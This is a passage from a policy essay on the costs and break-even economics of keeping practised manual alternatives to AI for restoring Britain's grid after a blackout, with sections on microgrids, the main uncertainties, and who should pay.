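Britain uses about 30 GW on average. If each kilowatt-hour not supplied costs €6 to €18, a nationwide blackout would cost roughly £160 million to £460 million an hour. A loss of £100 million an hour would therefore mean that between a fifth and two-thirds of customers were still without power during the restart.

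These estimates are less reliable for long blackouts. Losses may slow after the first day as people postpone purchases and shops open and take cash. They may also speed up as hospitals run out of diesel, water pressure fails and food spoils. The Spanish figures come from one mild spring day, so they can't show which effect would be stronger. Estimates of lost output also leave out most of the harm to people's health.

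### When would the spending pay off?

A safeguard breaks even when the yearly cost equals the loss it prevents multiplied by the yearly chance of needing it:

break-even chance per year = annual cost / loss avoided

Suppose a country spends £50 million a year on a safeguard that would shorten a blackout by 48 hours, and each hour of blackout costs £100 million. The safeguard would avoid a loss of £4.8 billion, and a year's spending is about 1% of that. The spending is worthwhile if the country would need the safeguard more than about once a century.

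The relevant event is a blackout in which operators cannot rely on AI and would otherwise have no practised alternative, which is much rarer than a blackout alone. If a national blackout had a 2% chance each year, and AI was missing or wrong in one blackout out of ten, the chance of both would be 0.2% a year. Multiplying that by £4.8 billion would justify spending up to £9.6 million a year, which is within the range for package one.

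The answer changes greatly with the time saved:

| Time saved by package one | Low case, £3.8m a year | High case, £23.8m a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0.08%, or once in about 1,260 years | 0.5%, or once in about 200 years |
| 8 hours | 0.5%, or once in about 210 years | 3%, or once in about 34 years |

If practice saved only eight hours, a 0.2% yearly chance would justify spending £1.6 million a year, less than half of the low case. That money would be best spent on the cheapest items, such as shifts without AI and an up-to-date printed plan.

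Package two needs a separate calculation because microgrids protect only their own customers and do not shorten the blackout for everyone else. In the low case, 250 MW of microgrids running for 48 hours would supply 12 GWh. At the British average of £17 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth about £200 million, so spending £40 million a year would break even only if the country needed the microgrids once every five years. To break even once a century, the electricity would have to be worth about £330 per kilowatt-hour, almost 20 times the average.

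Electricity for an operating theatre or a city's water pumps may well be worth that much. For most other sites, the risk of losing AI could not by itself justify a microgrid, although lower bills and protection against storms might.

The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a small cost that is certain. People often pay more than the expected loss for protection, as when they insure a house, and governments may reasonably do the same for a disaster that would kill people. This is a reason to spend somewhat more than the break-even amount, but it does not determine how much more.

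### What nobody knows

Nobody knows how likely a national blackout is. Britain has had no total shutdown since it began running its grid as one national system in 1938. If the risk had been the same every year, 88 years without a shutdown would be unlikely at a yearly chance above about 3.4%. The record is little help in judging whether the true figure is 2% or 0.02%, and the grid has changed so much that the early decades are of limited use.

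The chance that AI fails in the same emergency is even harder to estimate, partly because a faulty model could cause both the emergency and the failure. If the chance of failure in the example were one in two instead of one in ten, the justified spending would rise from £9.6 million to £48 million a year, about twice the high case of package one.

How much time a practised manual route would save is also unknown. Drills that time crews with and without practice could narrow the range, but a full answer would need a real blackout.

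The other inputs are uncertain but easier to determine. NESO and the network companies could count the sites that lack backup power or an independent voice link, and suppliers could quote prices for the equipment. Operators could measure what AI saves by comparing its recommendations with what staff would have done. These figures could change the estimate for package one considerably within its range, and collecting them would cost little compared with the package.

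### Who should pay?

Electricity customers already pay for black start. In Britain, suppliers pay NESO's balancing charges and pass them on in bills. Network companies recover the cost of approved investments through regulated charges, which customers also pay. NESO proposed that distribution operators recover the cost of restoration zones the same way.

Customers should probably pay for most of package one too, because a faster restart benefits everyone connected to the grid, and no company could limit that benefit to customers who paid for it. A charge on each unit of electricity would be fairer than an equal charge for every household, because heavy users would pay more.

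There is also a good case for funding this independence from the savings that AI produces. If the solar forecast saves £30 million a year, that alone would pay for the high case of package one. Regulators could let companies count the savings from an AI system only after subtracting the cost of a tested way to work without it. Companies would then have to consider that cost when they choose the system, instead of leaving customers to bear the consequences in a blackout.

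Utilities could also require AI suppliers to pay for tests with their service switched off. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover this, so customers might still pay. But a supplier whose product is easy to do without could charge less, which would give others a reason to design theirs the same way.

The owners of critical sites should pay for the part of a microgrid that lowers their own bills. Public money is easier to justify for the rest, particularly at hospitals and waterworks, because people far beyond the site depend on them. Water companies can recover the cost from their customers, but a public hospital might have to take the money from patient care unless the government pays.
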